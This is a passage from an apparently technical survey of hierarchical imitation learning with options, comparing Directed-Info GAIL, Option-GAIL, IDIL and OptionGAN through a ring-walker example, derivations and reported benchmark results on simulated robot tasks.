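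On the ring with alternating laps, this procedure can succeed where GAIL fails. Suppose pre-training has found the right rule, which is to change the code only in cell 0. Codes copied from a demonstration then change every four steps. The added reward heavily penalises a rollout if its code changes outside cell 0 or stays the same in cell 0. To avoid the penalty, the walker must be in cell 0 at every fourth step and never in between. A low-level policy whose only memory is the code can do this only by walking a complete lap in one direction under each code. The walker must also go in both directions equally often to satisfy the discriminator, so the two codes must correspond to opposite directions. The walker that tosses a coin at every step is therefore no longer optimal.

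A walker that starts with an anticlockwise lap and then alternates has the same long-run frequencies and earns the same added reward. The objective therefore still does not determine which code goes with which direction, except through the slight effect of discounting.

### The link to expectation-maximization

Sharma and colleagues relate their method to earlier work by Daniel, van Hoof and colleagues (2016), who learned options from demonstrations by expectation-maximization. This procedure alternates between estimating which option was active at each step and refitting the policies to those estimates. After merging the termination rule and the choice of the next option into one variable $c_t$, Sharma and colleagues write its objective as

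$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{p(c_{t-1},c_t|\tau)}\big[\log p(c_t|s_t,c_{t-1})\big] + \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{p(c_t|\tau)}\big[\log \pi(a_t|s_t,c_t)\big].$$

The left-hand sum fits the high-level policy, and the right-hand sum fits the low-level policy. In Directed-Info GAIL, the directed-information term matches the left-hand sum, except that it averages over the learner's rollouts instead of the demonstrations, and GAIL's adversarial loss replaces the right-hand sum. Sharma and colleagues therefore describe their method as a generative adversarial version of learning options from demonstrations.

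The paper overstates the connection when it calls the pre-training stage "exactly equivalent" to this objective, with variational inference in place of expectation-maximization. The averages above use $p(c_t|\tau)$, which depends on the whole demonstration, including the action at time $t$ and everything after it. The pre-training encoder receives only $s_t$ and $c_{t-1}$, so the two approaches can learn different codes.

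### When the demonstrator's choice is not visible in advance

InfoGAIL rewards codes that can be inferred from the actions. In Directed-Info GAIL, the posterior network predicts $c_t$ before the action occurs, so the reward favours codes that are predictable from the past. An action taken under $c_t$ affects this reward only by leading to a state where the next code is easier or harder to predict.

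The earlier workshop version, *Learning Hierarchical Policies from Unsegmented Demonstrations using Causal Information* by Sharma, Sharma and colleagues, is less clear about timing. In the text, the previous sub-task and the current state-action pair together select the next sub-task, but in the network diagram the encoder receives only the current state and the previous code.

The timing matters if the ring demonstrator tosses a fair coin in cell 0 before each lap to choose its direction. The natural codes are "clockwise" and "anticlockwise", chosen in cell 0 and kept for the lap. Before each lap, the uncertainty about the next code is $\log 2 = 0.693$ nats, and the walker's past and current positions do not reduce it. During the lap, there is no uncertainty to reduce. The directed information from trajectory to codes is therefore 0.

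The mutual information between the codes and the whole recording is 0.693 nats per lap, because the next action reveals the code. All of this information flows from codes to actions, so the two correct options score no higher on directed information than a single code that never changes.

Pre-training cannot learn these two options either. In cell 0, the encoder has no information about which way the demonstrator is about to go, so its code matches the direction only half the time. The decoder therefore learns to pick each direction with equal probability in cell 0, whatever the code. Expectation-maximization can learn the two options because its estimate of the active option uses the action.

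With three codes, the autoencoder has another solution. The encoder always assigns a neutral code in cell 0. One step later it assigns "clockwise" if the walker is in cell 1 or "anticlockwise" if it is in cell 3, and it keeps that code until the lap ends. The low-level policy picks the direction at random under the neutral code, and the next code records the result. This imitates the demonstrator perfectly, although the codes no longer correspond to its two options. Two codes would be too few, because the code in cell 0 has to differ from both codes used in cell 2, or the encoder could not always determine whether a walker in cell 1 or 3 had just left cell 0 or was about to return to it.

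### The missing entropy term

Chen, Lan and Aggarwal (2022), in *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, object to leaving out $H(c)$. Without it, the lower bound is a sum of log-probabilities, which is never positive. Directed information is never negative, so this bound is uninformative. They also call it "trivial to solve". For example, a high-level policy that always picks the same code, together with a network that always predicts that code with probability 1, reaches the maximum of zero.

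Their own method keeps an entropy term and also changes the timing. In the notation used here, their bound is

$$\sum_t \Big( H(c_t \mid c_{1:t-1}, \tau_{1:t}) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c_t \mid c_{1:t-1}, \tau_{1:t}, a_t, s_{t+1})\big] \Big).$$

The entropy is that of the high-level policy's choice, which is easy to compute, and the posterior network now receives the action that the code produced. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Tamboli and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar bound and writes the resulting reward as the logarithm of a ratio, the posterior network's probability for the code divided by the high-level policy's probability of choosing it. A constant code gives a reward of $\log(1/1) = 0$. A code that the high-level policy chose with probability 0.5, and that the posterior network then identifies with certainty from the action, gives a reward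 of $\log(1/0.5) = 0.693$.

The coin-tossing demonstrator shows how much the timing matters. The values below are in nats per lap and assume the best possible posterior network:

| Codes for the coin-tossing demonstrator | Directed information, action not yet known | Chen, Lan and Aggarwal's bound, action known | Mutual information with the whole recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |
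| "Clockwise" or "anticlockwise", chosen in cell 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Neutral in cell 0, then the direction of the lap | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

Restoring $H(c)$ to Sharma and colleagues' bound would therefore only raise the natural pair of codes from −0.693 to 0, tying it with a constant code. For the natural pair to score higher, the posterior network would also have to receive the action.

The objection applies to the objective as written, which optimises $\pi$ and $Q$ together, but not to the two-stage procedure that Sharma and colleagues ran. In that procedure, the codes come from the frozen encoder applied to the demonstrations, so the policy cannot switch to a constant code. The entropy $H(c)$ does not depend on the policy either, so omitting it does not change the policy's gradient.

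The reply's argument depends entirely on pre-training, where the reconstruction loss has to make the codes informative. On the ring with alternating laps, a decoder without useful codes has a loss of 0.693 per step, and a decoder that knows the direction has a loss of 0. But if the prior makes two codes equally likely at every step, choosing one with certainty adds a divergence of 0.693, so both solutions have the same total loss. A prior that makes codes likely to persist would favour the informative ones. Sharma and colleagues also say that the pre-trained codes prevent mode collapse in the adversarial stage.

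Freezing $Q$ also prevents adversarial training from correcting a poor high-level policy. Chen, Lan and Aggarwal blame this for Directed-Info GAIL doing worse than plain GAIL in their robot tests.

### Four rooms and two circles

The first experiment used a grid of 15 by 11 cells, divided into four rooms joined by corridors. The agent started in a random cell and had to take the shortest path to an apple in a randomly chosen room. The demonstrations came from Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths. The latent code had four possible values.

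The codes corresponded to recognisable routes. With the rooms numbered clockwise from the top left, one code led the agent from room 1 to room 3 and from room 2 to room 4, and another reversed these routes. A third led from rooms 2 and 4 into the horizontal corridor. Plots of individual runs show the high-level policy changing codes on the way to the apple, but Sharma and colleagues give no success rate.

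Circle-World is the experiment closest to the ring. A point starts at the origin, draws a clockwise circle whose radius varies between demonstrations, and then retraces it anticlockwise. The state is only the point's position, so the demonstrations include two opposite actions for each position. With two codes, Directed-Info GAIL split the demonstrations into a clockwise and an anticlockwise part, but this required an extra penalty on switching during pre-training.

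Sharma and colleagues then replaced the learned high-level policy with one that used the codes in the opposite order. The point drew the anticlockwise circle first, an order that no demonstration contained. This shows that the codes controlled the direction and that the low-level policies worked in a new order. It does not test whether the method can learn when to switch, because the researchers supplied the new order.

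The paper presents its Circle-World results as plots without scores. It reports no run of plain GAIL on this task, so there is no direct comparison to test the occupancy argument's prediction that GAIL will fail there.

### Simulated robots

The paper does give scores for four standard control problems. In the two pendulum tasks, the agent swings a pendulum up or balances a pole on a cart. Hopper and Walker are simulated robots with one and two legs. The table shows average returns and standard deviations over 300 episodes, and higher is better:

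| Task | GAIL | Autoencoder alone | Directed-Info GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −121 ± 94 | −143 ± 96 | −125 ± 104 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 ± 15 | 219 ± 8 | 1,000 ± 15 |
| Hopper | 3,623 ± 51 | 499 ± 86 | 3,662 ± 22 |
| Walker | 4,858 ± 302 | 1,550 ± 794 | 5,084 ± 356 |

Adversarial training clearly improved on the autoencoder, whose errors accumulate as in behavioural cloning. Directed-Info GAIL's advantage over GAIL was small, about 1% on Hopper and 5% on Walker. The standard deviations measure variation between episodes, so they don't show how much the averages would vary between training runs.

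The codes also have little to add on these tasks. The demonstrators were policies trained with PPO, which normally choose actions from the current state alone, and GAIL can match a memoryless demonstrator without codes. On Hopper and Walker, the codes followed the jumping, mid-air and landing phases of each stride, and plots show that different codes covered different regions of the state space. The codes thus mostly repeated information already in the state. Using eight codes instead of four on Hopper produced similar phases.

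In the more demanding pick-and-place task, a robot arm has to grasp an object and carry it to a goal, with both positions chosen at random in each episode. From 500 demonstrations, Directed-Info GAIL correctly separated picking from placing, but the policy it learned could not do the task. The arm reached the object but repeatedly failed to grasp it, as did an arm trained with GAIL.

Sharma and colleagues then added an L2 loss, which penalises the squared distance between the policy's action and the demonstrator's in states from the demonstrations. This is a form of behavioural cloning, and it helped both methods. The returns below are averages over 100 episodes:

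| Method | Without the L2 loss | With the L2 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder alone | −14.07 | – |
| GAIL | −13.29 | −12.05 |
| Directed-Info GAIL | −11.74 | −9.47 |

The return understates progress on this task, because grasping the object and then dropping it or moving it the wrong way earns a lower return than never grasping it. Sharma and colleagues report that in videos of the runs with the L2 loss, Directed-Info GAIL succeeded much more often than GAIL, but they give no success rates. When Directed-Info GAIL failed, the arm had usually grasped the object but then dropped it, took it to the wrong place or ran out of time. With GAIL, the gripper often closed too early or not at all.

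Sharma and colleagues suggest that the code helps because the states just before and just after a grasp are very similar but require different actions. This is the same kind of ambiguity as on the ring, so pick-and-place is the paper's best evidence that a changing code supplies useful memory.

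## Matching options together with states and actions: Option-GAIL

Directed-Info GAIL lets the code change during a rollout, but its discriminator compares only states and actions, and its high-level policy stops learning after pre-training. Option-GAIL, by Jing and colleagues, gives its discriminator the current and previous options along with each state-action pair, and updates the high-level and low-level policies together in each round of training. The demonstrations contain no options, so the algorithm labels them with its current policy and relabels them as the policy improves.

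### Options in full and in one-step form

*DAC* (Zhang and Whiteson, 2019) formally defines an option $o$ as a policy $\pi_o(a|s)$, an initiation set $I_o$ of states where the option can start, and a termination function $\beta_o(s)$, which gives the probability that the option ends on arrival in state $s$.

When the agent reaches state $s$, it ends the previous option $o'$ with probability $\beta_{o'}(s)$ and draws a new one from the master policy $\pi_O(o|s)$. Otherwise it keeps $o'$. It then samples an action from the active option's policy.

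Learning initiation sets and termination functions directly is awkward, so Jing and colleagues make two assumptions. Every option can start in every state, and an option that ends always gives way to a different one. They can then describe the whole model with a high-level policy $\pi_H$ and a low-level policy $\pi_L$:

$$\pi_H(o|s,o') = \beta_{o'}(s)\,\pi_O(o|s) + \big(1-\beta_{o'}(s)\big)\,\mathbf{1}[o=o'], \qquad \pi_L(a|s,o) = \pi_o(a|s).$$

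The indicator $\mathbf{1}[o=o']$ is 1 if the option stays the same and 0 otherwise. The first step has no previous option, so it uses a placeholder that ends immediately. This is the one-step form because the agent chooses an option at every step, even if it usually chooses the same one again.

Because options are assumed to always change when they end, the termination probability can be recovered as $1-\pi_H(o'|s,o')$. Without this assumption, a 0.8 probability of keeping the same option would be ambiguous. The option might end with probability 0.2 and always change, or end with probability 0.4 and be chosen again half the time.

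The same assumption matters on the ring. A master policy that depends only on the state has the same probabilities in cell 0 after a clockwise lap as after an anticlockwise one, so it cannot reliably alternate directions. If the agent must switch to a different option whenever one ends, two options alternate automatically. Strictly, the formula above should then rescale $\pi_O$ over the remaining options.

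Jing and colleagues avoid this complication by training $\pi_H(o|s,o')$ directly as a neural network. They present the one-step model as equivalent to the full one, but a freely trained $\pi_H$ is more general when there are more than two options. With four options, it has 12 free probabilities in each state, while the full model has seven (four for termination and three for the master policy). Chen, Lan and Aggarwal add that a separate termination function blocks the master policy's gradient whenever the current option continues, which is another reason to use a single network.

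### The option-occupancy measure

The option-occupancy measure extends the ordinary occupancy measure to combinations of state, action, current option and previous option:

$$\rho(s,a,o,o') = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a,\,o_t=o,\,o_{t-1}=o').$$

Jing and colleagues prove that only one pair of policies can produce a given measure of this kind. Both policies follow from it by division:

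$$\pi_H(o|s,o') = \frac{\sum_a \rho(s,a,o,o')}{\sum_{a,o}\rho(s,a,o,o')}, \qquad \pi_L(a|s,o) = \frac{\sum_{o'}\rho(s,a,o,o')}{\sum_{a,o'}\rho(s,a,o,o')}.$$

As with ordinary policies, the measure says nothing about situations that never occur.

The proof treats $(s,o')$ as an enlarged state and $(a,o)$ as an enlarged action. This makes the agent's memory part of the state, so its behaviour is memoryless in the enlarged process. Ho and Ermon's one-to-one correspondence between memoryless policies and occupancy measures then applies. The correspondence fails for the ordinary measure $\rho(s,a)$ because summing over the options discards the memory, and many pairs of policies have the same $\rho(s,a)$.

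The ring shows why the previous option has to be included. Suppose every step has a label, C for the clockwise option and N for the anticlockwise one. In cell 0, the alternating demonstrator always changes option, so the combinations "C after N" and "N after C" each have frequency 1/8. A walker that tosses a coin before each lap repeats its option half the time, so all four combinations in cell 0 have frequency 1/16. The division above gives $\pi_H(N|0,C)=1$ for the demonstrator and 1/2 for the walker.

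Without the previous option, the two walkers have identical frequencies, because each uses C and N equally often in every cell. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the demonstrator for the other behaviours on the ring, calculated from long-run frequencies and with a maximum of 0.693:

| Imitator | Comparing $(s,a)$ | Comparing $(s,a,o)$ | Comparing $(s,a,o,o')$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss before each lap | 0 | 0 | 0.054 |
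| Coin toss once per demonstration | 0 | 0 | 0.173 |
| Coin toss at every step | 0 | 0 | 0.216 |

Adding only the current option makes no difference here because it can already be inferred from the action. Adding the previous option as well distinguishes all three imitators from the demonstrator. The divergence is smallest for the walker that tosses a coin before each lap, since it differs from the demonstrator only in cell 0 and changes option there half the time. The walker that tosses a coin once per demonstration also differs only in cell 0, but it never changes option there.

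*Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2025) uses the same formulation, describing hierarchical imitation as matching two option-occupancy measures. The calculation requires option labels, but real demonstrations don't include them, and most of the algorithm's difficulty lies in supplying them.

### Labelling the demonstrations

Option-GAIL alternates between two steps, in the manner of expectation-maximization. The E-step labels the demonstrations and the M-step trains the discriminator and the policies.

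The E-step looks for the option sequence that best explains each recording, on the assumption that the current policy produced it. A recording of $T$ steps has $K^T$ possible labellings with $K$ options, far too many to check one by one. The Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for finding the most probable sequence of hidden states, avoids this by keeping only the best labelling that ends in each option. Its score at step $t$ is

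$$\alpha_t(o) = \log\pi_L(a_t|s_t,o) + \max_{o'}\big[\alpha_{t-1}(o') + \log\pi_H(o|s_t,o')\big].$$

The algorithm also stores which previous option gave each maximum. At the end of the recording, it picks the option with the highest score and traces the stored options back to the start. Each step compares $K^2$ pairs of options, so the algorithm runs in $O(TK^2)$ time, with about 16,000 comparisons for 1,000 steps and four options. Jing and colleagues found that this took between 0.07% and 0.16% of total training time.

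A three-step calculation shows how this works. Suppose the recorded actions are clockwise, anticlockwise, anticlockwise. Each option takes its own direction with probability 0.9 and persists to the next step with probability 0.8, whatever the cell, and the two options are equally likely at the start. The table gives the probability of the best labelling so far that ends in each option:

| Step | Recorded action | Best labelling ending in C | Best labelling ending in N |
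|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clockwise | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 2 | Anticlockwise | 0.036 | 0.081 |
| 3 | Anticlockwise | 0.0029 | 0.0583 |

The best labelling of the first two steps that ends in N is C, N. Its probability is $0.45 \times 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.081$, where 0.2 is the chance of switching. Continuing in N at step 3 multiplies this by $0.8 \times 0.9$ and gives 0.0583. The best labelling of the whole recording is therefore C, N, N. Labelling every step N avoids the switch, but a clockwise first step is unlikely under N, so the probability is only 0.0259.

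The persistence probability also smooths the labels. If the actions are clockwise, anticlockwise, clockwise, then the labels C, C, C have probability 0.0259 and C, N, C only 0.0146, so the algorithm treats the middle step as a slip. This is useful if the demonstrator is noisy, but it would also hide a real mode that lasts for one step.

This labelling overcomes a weakness of Directed-Info GAIL, whose encoder has to predict the code before it receives the action. If the demonstrator tosses a coin before each lap, Viterbi can label the step out of cell 0 correctly because its input includes the direction of that step. It also uses the states and actions that follow. The trained policy doesn't need this later information when it runs, because $\pi_H$ chooses the next option from only the current state and the previous option.

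### Training the discriminator and both policies

The M-step follows GAIL but adds options to the inputs. The policy runs in the environment and records its options, and the discriminator $D(s,a,o,o')$ learns to distinguish these rollouts from the labelled demonstrations. The cost of each step is $c(s,a,o,o')=\log D(s,a,o,o')$, and the objective also rewards entropy in the policies' choices. In the settings that Jing and colleagues list, only the high-level policy receives this entropy reward, with a weight of 0.01.

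To update both policies, Jing and colleagues adapt a result by Zhang and Whiteson, who showed how to treat option learning as two ordinary decision problems that share the same experience. Zhang and Whiteson's rewards did not depend on options, so Jing and colleagues redefine the reward for each problem:

| Problem | State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level | $(s_t,o_{t-1})$ | $o_t$ | $-\sum_a \pi_L(a\mid s_t,o_t)\,c(s_t,a,o_t,o_{t-1})$ |
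| Low-level | $(s_t,o_t)$ | $a_t$ | $-\sum_{o'} p(o'\mid s_t,o_t)\,c(s_t,a_t,o_t,o')$ |

The high-level reward averages over the actions the chosen option might take, and the low-level reward averages over the previous options that might have led to the current one. In practice, both problems replace these averages with the cost of the step that actually occurred, and PPO solves each problem.

The problems are linked because each policy is part of the other's environment. Changing how an option acts affects what happens when it is chosen, and changing which options are chosen affects the situations in which each one has to act. Zhang and Whiteson note that in theory the two policies should take turns learning from separate samples, so that each one's environment stays fixed while it learns. Using the same samples for both makes better use of the data.

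The ring example shows how the reward trains the high-level policy. If the imitator tosses a coin before each lap and the demonstrations have the correct labels, then "C after N" in cell 0 has frequency 1/16 for the imitator and 1/8 for the demonstrator. The best discriminator outputs 1/3, and the reward is $-\log(1/3)=1.10$. "C after C" never occurs in the demonstrations, so the discriminator outputs 1 and the reward is 0. The same values apply to N. The high-level policy therefore learns to alternate, because changing direction after a lap earns 1.10 and repeating it earns 0. GAIL's discriminator would output 1/2 in every case, so the reward would be the same whether or not the direction changed.

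### What the convergence theorem covers

Jing and colleagues prove that training never increases the expected divergence between the policy's option-occupancy measure and that of the labelled demonstrations. Since a divergence cannot be negative, its values must converge. The theorem assumes that the E-step samples option sequences from their posterior under the current policy, given the recorded states and actions, and that the M-step reduces the divergence in every round.

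The implementation departs from the sampling condition because it always uses the most probable labelling, which it finds with the Viterbi algorithm. In the three-step example, posterior sampling would return C, N, N about 61% of the time, N, N, N about 27% of the time and one of the other six labellings otherwise. Viterbi returns C, N, N every time. Jing and colleagues chose it because it needs only one option sequence per recording, and they report that training still converged in their experiments. A limited number of gradient updates to a discriminator and two policies also cannot guarantee a reduction in every round.

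The proof also departs from the theorem by replacing the posterior given the whole recording with $p(o,o'|s,a)$, which depends on a single state-action pair. With this substitution, the divergence after labelling equals the ordinary state-action divergence.

On the ring, labelling each state-action pair separately would remove the benefit of including options. The imitator that tosses a coin before each lap already has a state-action divergence of 0. Given only a clockwise step from cell 0, its policy makes "C after C" and "C after N" equally likely. The labelled demonstrations would therefore match the imitator's own rollouts exactly, and it would never learn to alternate. Viterbi labels each recording as a whole, so its labels reflect the alternating laps and leave a divergence of 0.054 for training to reduce. The algorithm that Jing and colleagues ran uses Viterbi and can therefore learn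 to alternate, but their convergence proof covers only the version that labels pairs separately.

A divergence of zero does not guarantee that the policy is right. Jing and colleagues argue that at zero the policy must equal the demonstrator's. This holds if the demonstrations are labelled with the demonstrator's own options, but the algorithm infers the labels using its own policy. Suppose the imitator chooses between two options at random at every step and tosses a fair coin for its direction under both. Actions then carry no information about options, so posterior sampling labels the demonstrations at random too. All 32 combinations of cell, direction, current option and previous option have frequency 1/32 in both the rollouts and the labelled demonstrations, so the divergence is zero. The imitator's policy is the same random one that satisfies GAIL.

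Random differences between the options at the start of training may prevent this outcome, but the objective does not rule it out. Jing and colleagues write that their model guarantees option switching without a mutual-information term. Chen, Lan and Aggarwal disagree. They warn that without such a term the learned policy may degenerate into a single policy for the whole task, and the ring example supports their objection.

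### Results on four robot tasks

Jing and colleagues tested Option-GAIL on four simulated tasks. Hopper and Walker2d are the one-legged and two-legged robots from the previous experiments. In AntPush, a four-legged robot has to push an obstacle aside and enter the room behind it. In CloseMicrowave, a robot arm has to reach a microwave door and close it. The last two tasks give a bonus of 100 for success. The demonstrations contained 1,000 time steps for Hopper and CloseMicrowave, 5,000 for Walker2d and 50,000 for AntPush.

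Two of the comparison methods also use options. Hierarchical cloning, based on the method of Zhang and Paschalidis (2021), in *Provable Hierarchical Imitation Learning via EM*, fits both policy levels to the recorded actions without running them in the environment. The other method, which Jing and colleagues call GAIL-HRL, has the same kind of policy as Option-GAIL but a discriminator that receives only states and actions. All methods with options had four available. The scores are total rewards, with the variation between training runs:

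| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | AntPush | CloseMicrowave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 3,656 | 5,006 ± 36 | 116.6 ± 14.1 | 149.7 ± 16.3 |
| Behavioural cloning | 276 ± 31 | 589 ± 91 | 4.6 ± 2.7 | 26.0 ± 2.3 |
| GAIL | 535 ± 7 | 2,788 ± 2,234 | 54.8 ± 4.8 | 39.1 ± 12.9 |
| Hierarchical cloning | 971 ± 73 | 3,094 ± 107 | 89.2 ± 1.4 | 89.5 ± 15.4 |
| GAIL-HRL | 3,697 ± 1 | 3,688 ± 983 | 20.5 ± 6.9 | 57.0 ± 25.7 |
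| Option-GAIL | 3,700 ± 2 | 4,837 ± 100 | 95.0 ± 2.7 | 100.7 ± 21.3 |

Option-GAIL has the highest average on every task. GAIL-HRL is the most informative comparison because it isolates the effect of giving the discriminator options as input. This effect is negligible on Hopper, where both methods reach the demonstrator's level, but large on AntPush, where GAIL-HRL does even worse than plain GAIL. Giving a policy options can therefore hurt performance if nothing in the objective controls how it uses them.

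Hierarchical cloning comes close to Option-GAIL on AntPush and CloseMicrowave. Jing and colleagues suggest that cloning needs a lot of data and had enough on AntPush. This doesn't explain its result on CloseMicrowave, where it had only 1,000 steps, although results there vary widely between runs.

These gaps in the table are evidence that an option-aware discriminator makes training more effective. The theorem describes a different benefit, which is that Option-GAIL can distinguish between behaviours with the same state-action frequencies. The gaps do not show this benefit, because such behaviours earn the same expected return. Where GAIL-HRL scored below the demonstrator, it had therefore failed to match even the state-action frequencies.

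Most of the demonstrators had no obvious need for hidden modes either. The Hopper and Walker2d demonstrators were ordinary policies trained with PPO, and the demonstrator for closing the microwave door was a handcrafted feedback controller. Only the AntPush demonstrator was trained with an algorithm that learns options, Zhang and Whiteson's DAC.

### Removing parts of the method

Jing and colleagues changed one component of the method at a time on Walker2d. When they replaced the E-step with random option labels, performance fell and the high-level policy switched options less often. Since the rest of the method was unchanged, this shows that the inferred labels contribute to performance.

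Performance also fell when Jing and colleagues removed the previous option from the discriminator's input. The ring example suggests that such a discriminator cannot enforce the right order of options. But order alone doesn't affect the return when the state-action frequencies are correct, so the drop in return on Walker2d must have another cause. Jing and colleagues attribute it to a high-level policy that has too little guidance.

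In another version, they pre-trained the high-level policy for 50 epochs by hierarchical cloning and then froze it. This version scored below plain GAIL on Walker2d (892), Hopper (437) and AntPush (about 0), but well above it on CloseMicrowave (74.3). On the first three tasks it also scored below hierarchical cloning alone, so training the low-level policy around the frozen high-level policy reduced performance there.

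Jing and colleagues use this version as a stand-in for Sharma and colleagues' two-stage approach, but it lacks Directed-Info GAIL's autoencoder and reward for following the codes. In Sharma and colleagues' own runs, Directed-Info GAIL performed about as well as GAIL on Hopper.

In another variant, the option depended only on the current state, not on the previous option. It scored 3,254 on Hopper, close to the full method's score, but only 39.7 on AntPush and 33.3 on CloseMicrowave.

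The paper also plots the options inferred from the demonstrations and those used in the learned policy's rollouts over time. The two sets of options switch in similar patterns in Option-GAIL but often conflict in GAIL-HRL. This shows that the objective has the intended effect on the policy, but the options may not be the demonstrator's, since the learned policy supplied the labels for both.

### How far the scores can be trusted

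For GAIL, GAIL-HRL and Option-GAIL, Jing and colleagues evaluated the policy every 4,096 environment steps and kept the highest average score reached during training. For the two cloning methods, they evaluated the policy once, after 100 epochs. Taking the maximum favours methods whose performance fluctuates, and finding it requires the true reward, which an imitation learner would not normally have. When Chen, Lan and Aggarwal ran the original code on Hopper, Walker and AntPush, Option-GAIL did better than GAIL, but the performance of both fluctuated considerably during training.

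Only scores from the same paper are safe to compare, because the same method can score very differently in different papers. GAIL scored 535 on Hopper in Jing and colleagues' experiments and 3,623 in Sharma and colleagues'. The amount of demonstration data is a likely reason, because Jing and colleagues used only 1,000 steps, or one full-length episode. It may not be the only reason, because Seo and Unhelkar (2024), in *IDIL*, also used 1,000 steps for Hopper, and their behavioural cloning scored 861, compared with 276 in Jing and colleagues' experiments. Seo and Unhelkar had different recordings and a larger network.

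AntPush allows a closer check because Seo and Unhelkar used Jing and colleagues' own recordings. In their tests, Option-GAIL scored 98.9, close to the 95.0 that Jing and colleagues reported, but behavioural cloning scored 90.2, up from 4.6. IQ-Learn, an imitation method with neither options nor a discriminator, matched the demonstrator's score of 116.6. AntPush therefore does not require a policy with memory, and GAIL's low score there does not show that options are needed.

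Seo and Unhelkar also tested tasks where the demonstrator's intention really does change. In one of them, a point has to visit several landmarks. The demonstrator picks any unvisited landmark, goes to it and then picks another, while the recorded state contains only the point's position. The same position can thus call for opposite movements. In OneMover, an agent carries boxes to a truck, and the hidden variable is where it is heading next. The scores below are averages over three runs, again using the maximum during training:

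| Task | Demonstrator | Behavioural cloning | IQ-Learn | Option-GAIL | IDIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 5,274 | 3,065 | 5,185 | 4,178 | 5,249 |
| AntPush | 116.6 | 90.2 | 116.6 | 98.9 | 117.1 |
| Three landmarks | 22.3 | −7.1 | 6.1 | −11.3 | 20.6 |
| Five landmarks | 40.1 | −6.3 | −10.9 | −12.9 | 27.9 |
| OneMover | −46.8 | −200.0 | −45.7 | −200.0 | −45.5 |

Option-GAIL failed on the landmark tasks, the ones most similar to the problem it was meant to solve. Supplying the true intentions for 20% of the recordings raised its score only to −4.9 with three landmarks and −12.1 with five. On OneMover it did no better than behavioural cloning, while IQ-Learn succeeded without options. Seo and Unhelkar suspect that the discriminator performs poorly there because each of the roughly 1,000 discrete states becomes a separate input.

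Like Option-GAIL, Seo and Unhelkar's own method, IDIL, aims to match the two option-occupancy measures and labels the demonstrations with a Viterbi algorithm. It splits the matching into two smaller problems, one over states, actions and current options, and the other over states, current options and previous options. They prove that matching both is equivalent to matching the full measure. IDIL solves each problem with IQ-Learn, so it needs no discriminator.

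IDIL's success on the landmarks suggests that the target is sound and the problem is how Option-GAIL tries to reach it. But removing the discriminator was not enough, since a version of IDIL that had no discriminator and matched the full measure in one problem scored −4.6 with three landmarks and 4.2 with five. The comparison with Option-GAIL also somewhat favours IDIL, because Seo and Unhelkar tuned IDIL's settings by grid search and took Option-GAIL's from the original paper.

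## Training both policy levels together and learning a reward per option

Option-GAIL trains its two policy levels together, but it doesn't produce a reusable reward function. Once the policy matches the demonstrations, the best discriminator outputs one half for every step, so the reward derived from it is the same everywhere and could not train a second policy. Inverse reinforcement learning aims to learn a reward function that remains useful after training. Some methods learn a separate reward function for each option, while others learn a single one that takes the options as inputs.

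### A gate on the current state: OptionGAN

Henderson, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *OptionGAN*, pair each option's policy $\pi_o$ with its own reward $r_o$. A gate $g(o|s)$ gives every option a weight that depends on the current state, and the overall policy and reward are weighted averages:

$$\pi(a|s) = \sum_o g(o|s)\,\pi_o(a|s), \qquad R(s) = \sum_o g(o|s)\,r_o(s).$$

Each reward comes from a discriminator that receives only states. Henderson and colleagues want to learn from video eventually, and video does not record the demonstrator's actions. In each state, the discriminators and the gate minimise

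$$L(s) = \sum_o g(o|s)\,L_o(s) + L_{\text{reg}},$$

where $L_o$ is the classification loss of option $o$'s discriminator and $L_{\text{reg}}$ is a set of penalties. If the gate is a softmax over scores $z_o$, the gradient of the first term is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_o} = g(o|s)\Big(L_o(s) - \sum_i g(i|s)\,L_i(s)\Big).$$

Training therefore raises an option's weight wherever its discriminator does better than the weighted average, until one option has almost all the weight. A loss on the averaged output would instead train the discriminators to be accurate in combination. In 40 training runs, every gate weight in a million samples ended within 0.1 of 0 or 1.

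The penalties keep the options in use and distinct. One pulls each option's average share towards a target, two others shape how the gate's weights vary, and the last penalises mutual information between the outputs of different options. InfoGAIL instead maximises mutual information, because there it is measured between the code and the behaviour. After each discriminator update, reinforcement learning trains the options' policies on the combined reward $R(s)$. The gate learns from the classification problem.

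This gate cannot represent the demonstrator's behavior on the ring. Averaging over the options gives a memoryless policy $\pi(a|s)$, which completes the eight-step pattern with probability at most 1/256. A gate that always selects the same option in a given cell does even worse if each option always steps in its own direction, because the walker leaves cell 0 the same way every time. The reward $R(s)$ has the same limitation because it is a single number for each cell, regardless of what happened before.

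Leaving out the actions creates another problem on the ring. A walker that only goes clockwise spends a quarter of its time in each cell, just like the demonstrator, so discriminators that receive only the cell cannot detect that the other direction is missing. GAIL's discriminator can detect this because it also receives the action. The simulated robots are less affected because their states include velocities.

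Henderson and colleagues compared OptionGAN with the same method without options, with ten training runs each. The differences on ordinary Hopper and Walker were small. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the score rose from 3,213 without options to 3,715 with two options and 3,616 with four.

The gains were larger when the demonstrations came from robots under 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5 times Earth's gravity and the learner had to move under normal gravity. Four options raised the score from 2,775 to 3,464 on Hopper, from 1,296 to 2,219 on HalfCheetah and from 3,230 to 3,769 on Walker. The gate assigned much of the 0.75-gravity data to one option and much of the 1.25-gravity data to another. A gate that sees only the state can handle this variation because it lies between recordings and is visible in the robot's state.

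Henderson and colleagues call this one-shot transfer, but the discriminators that provide the rewards are trained alongside the policy in the normal-gravity environment. The experiment shows that OptionGAN can learn from mismatched demonstrations, but it does not test whether a reward learned beforehand works in a new environment.

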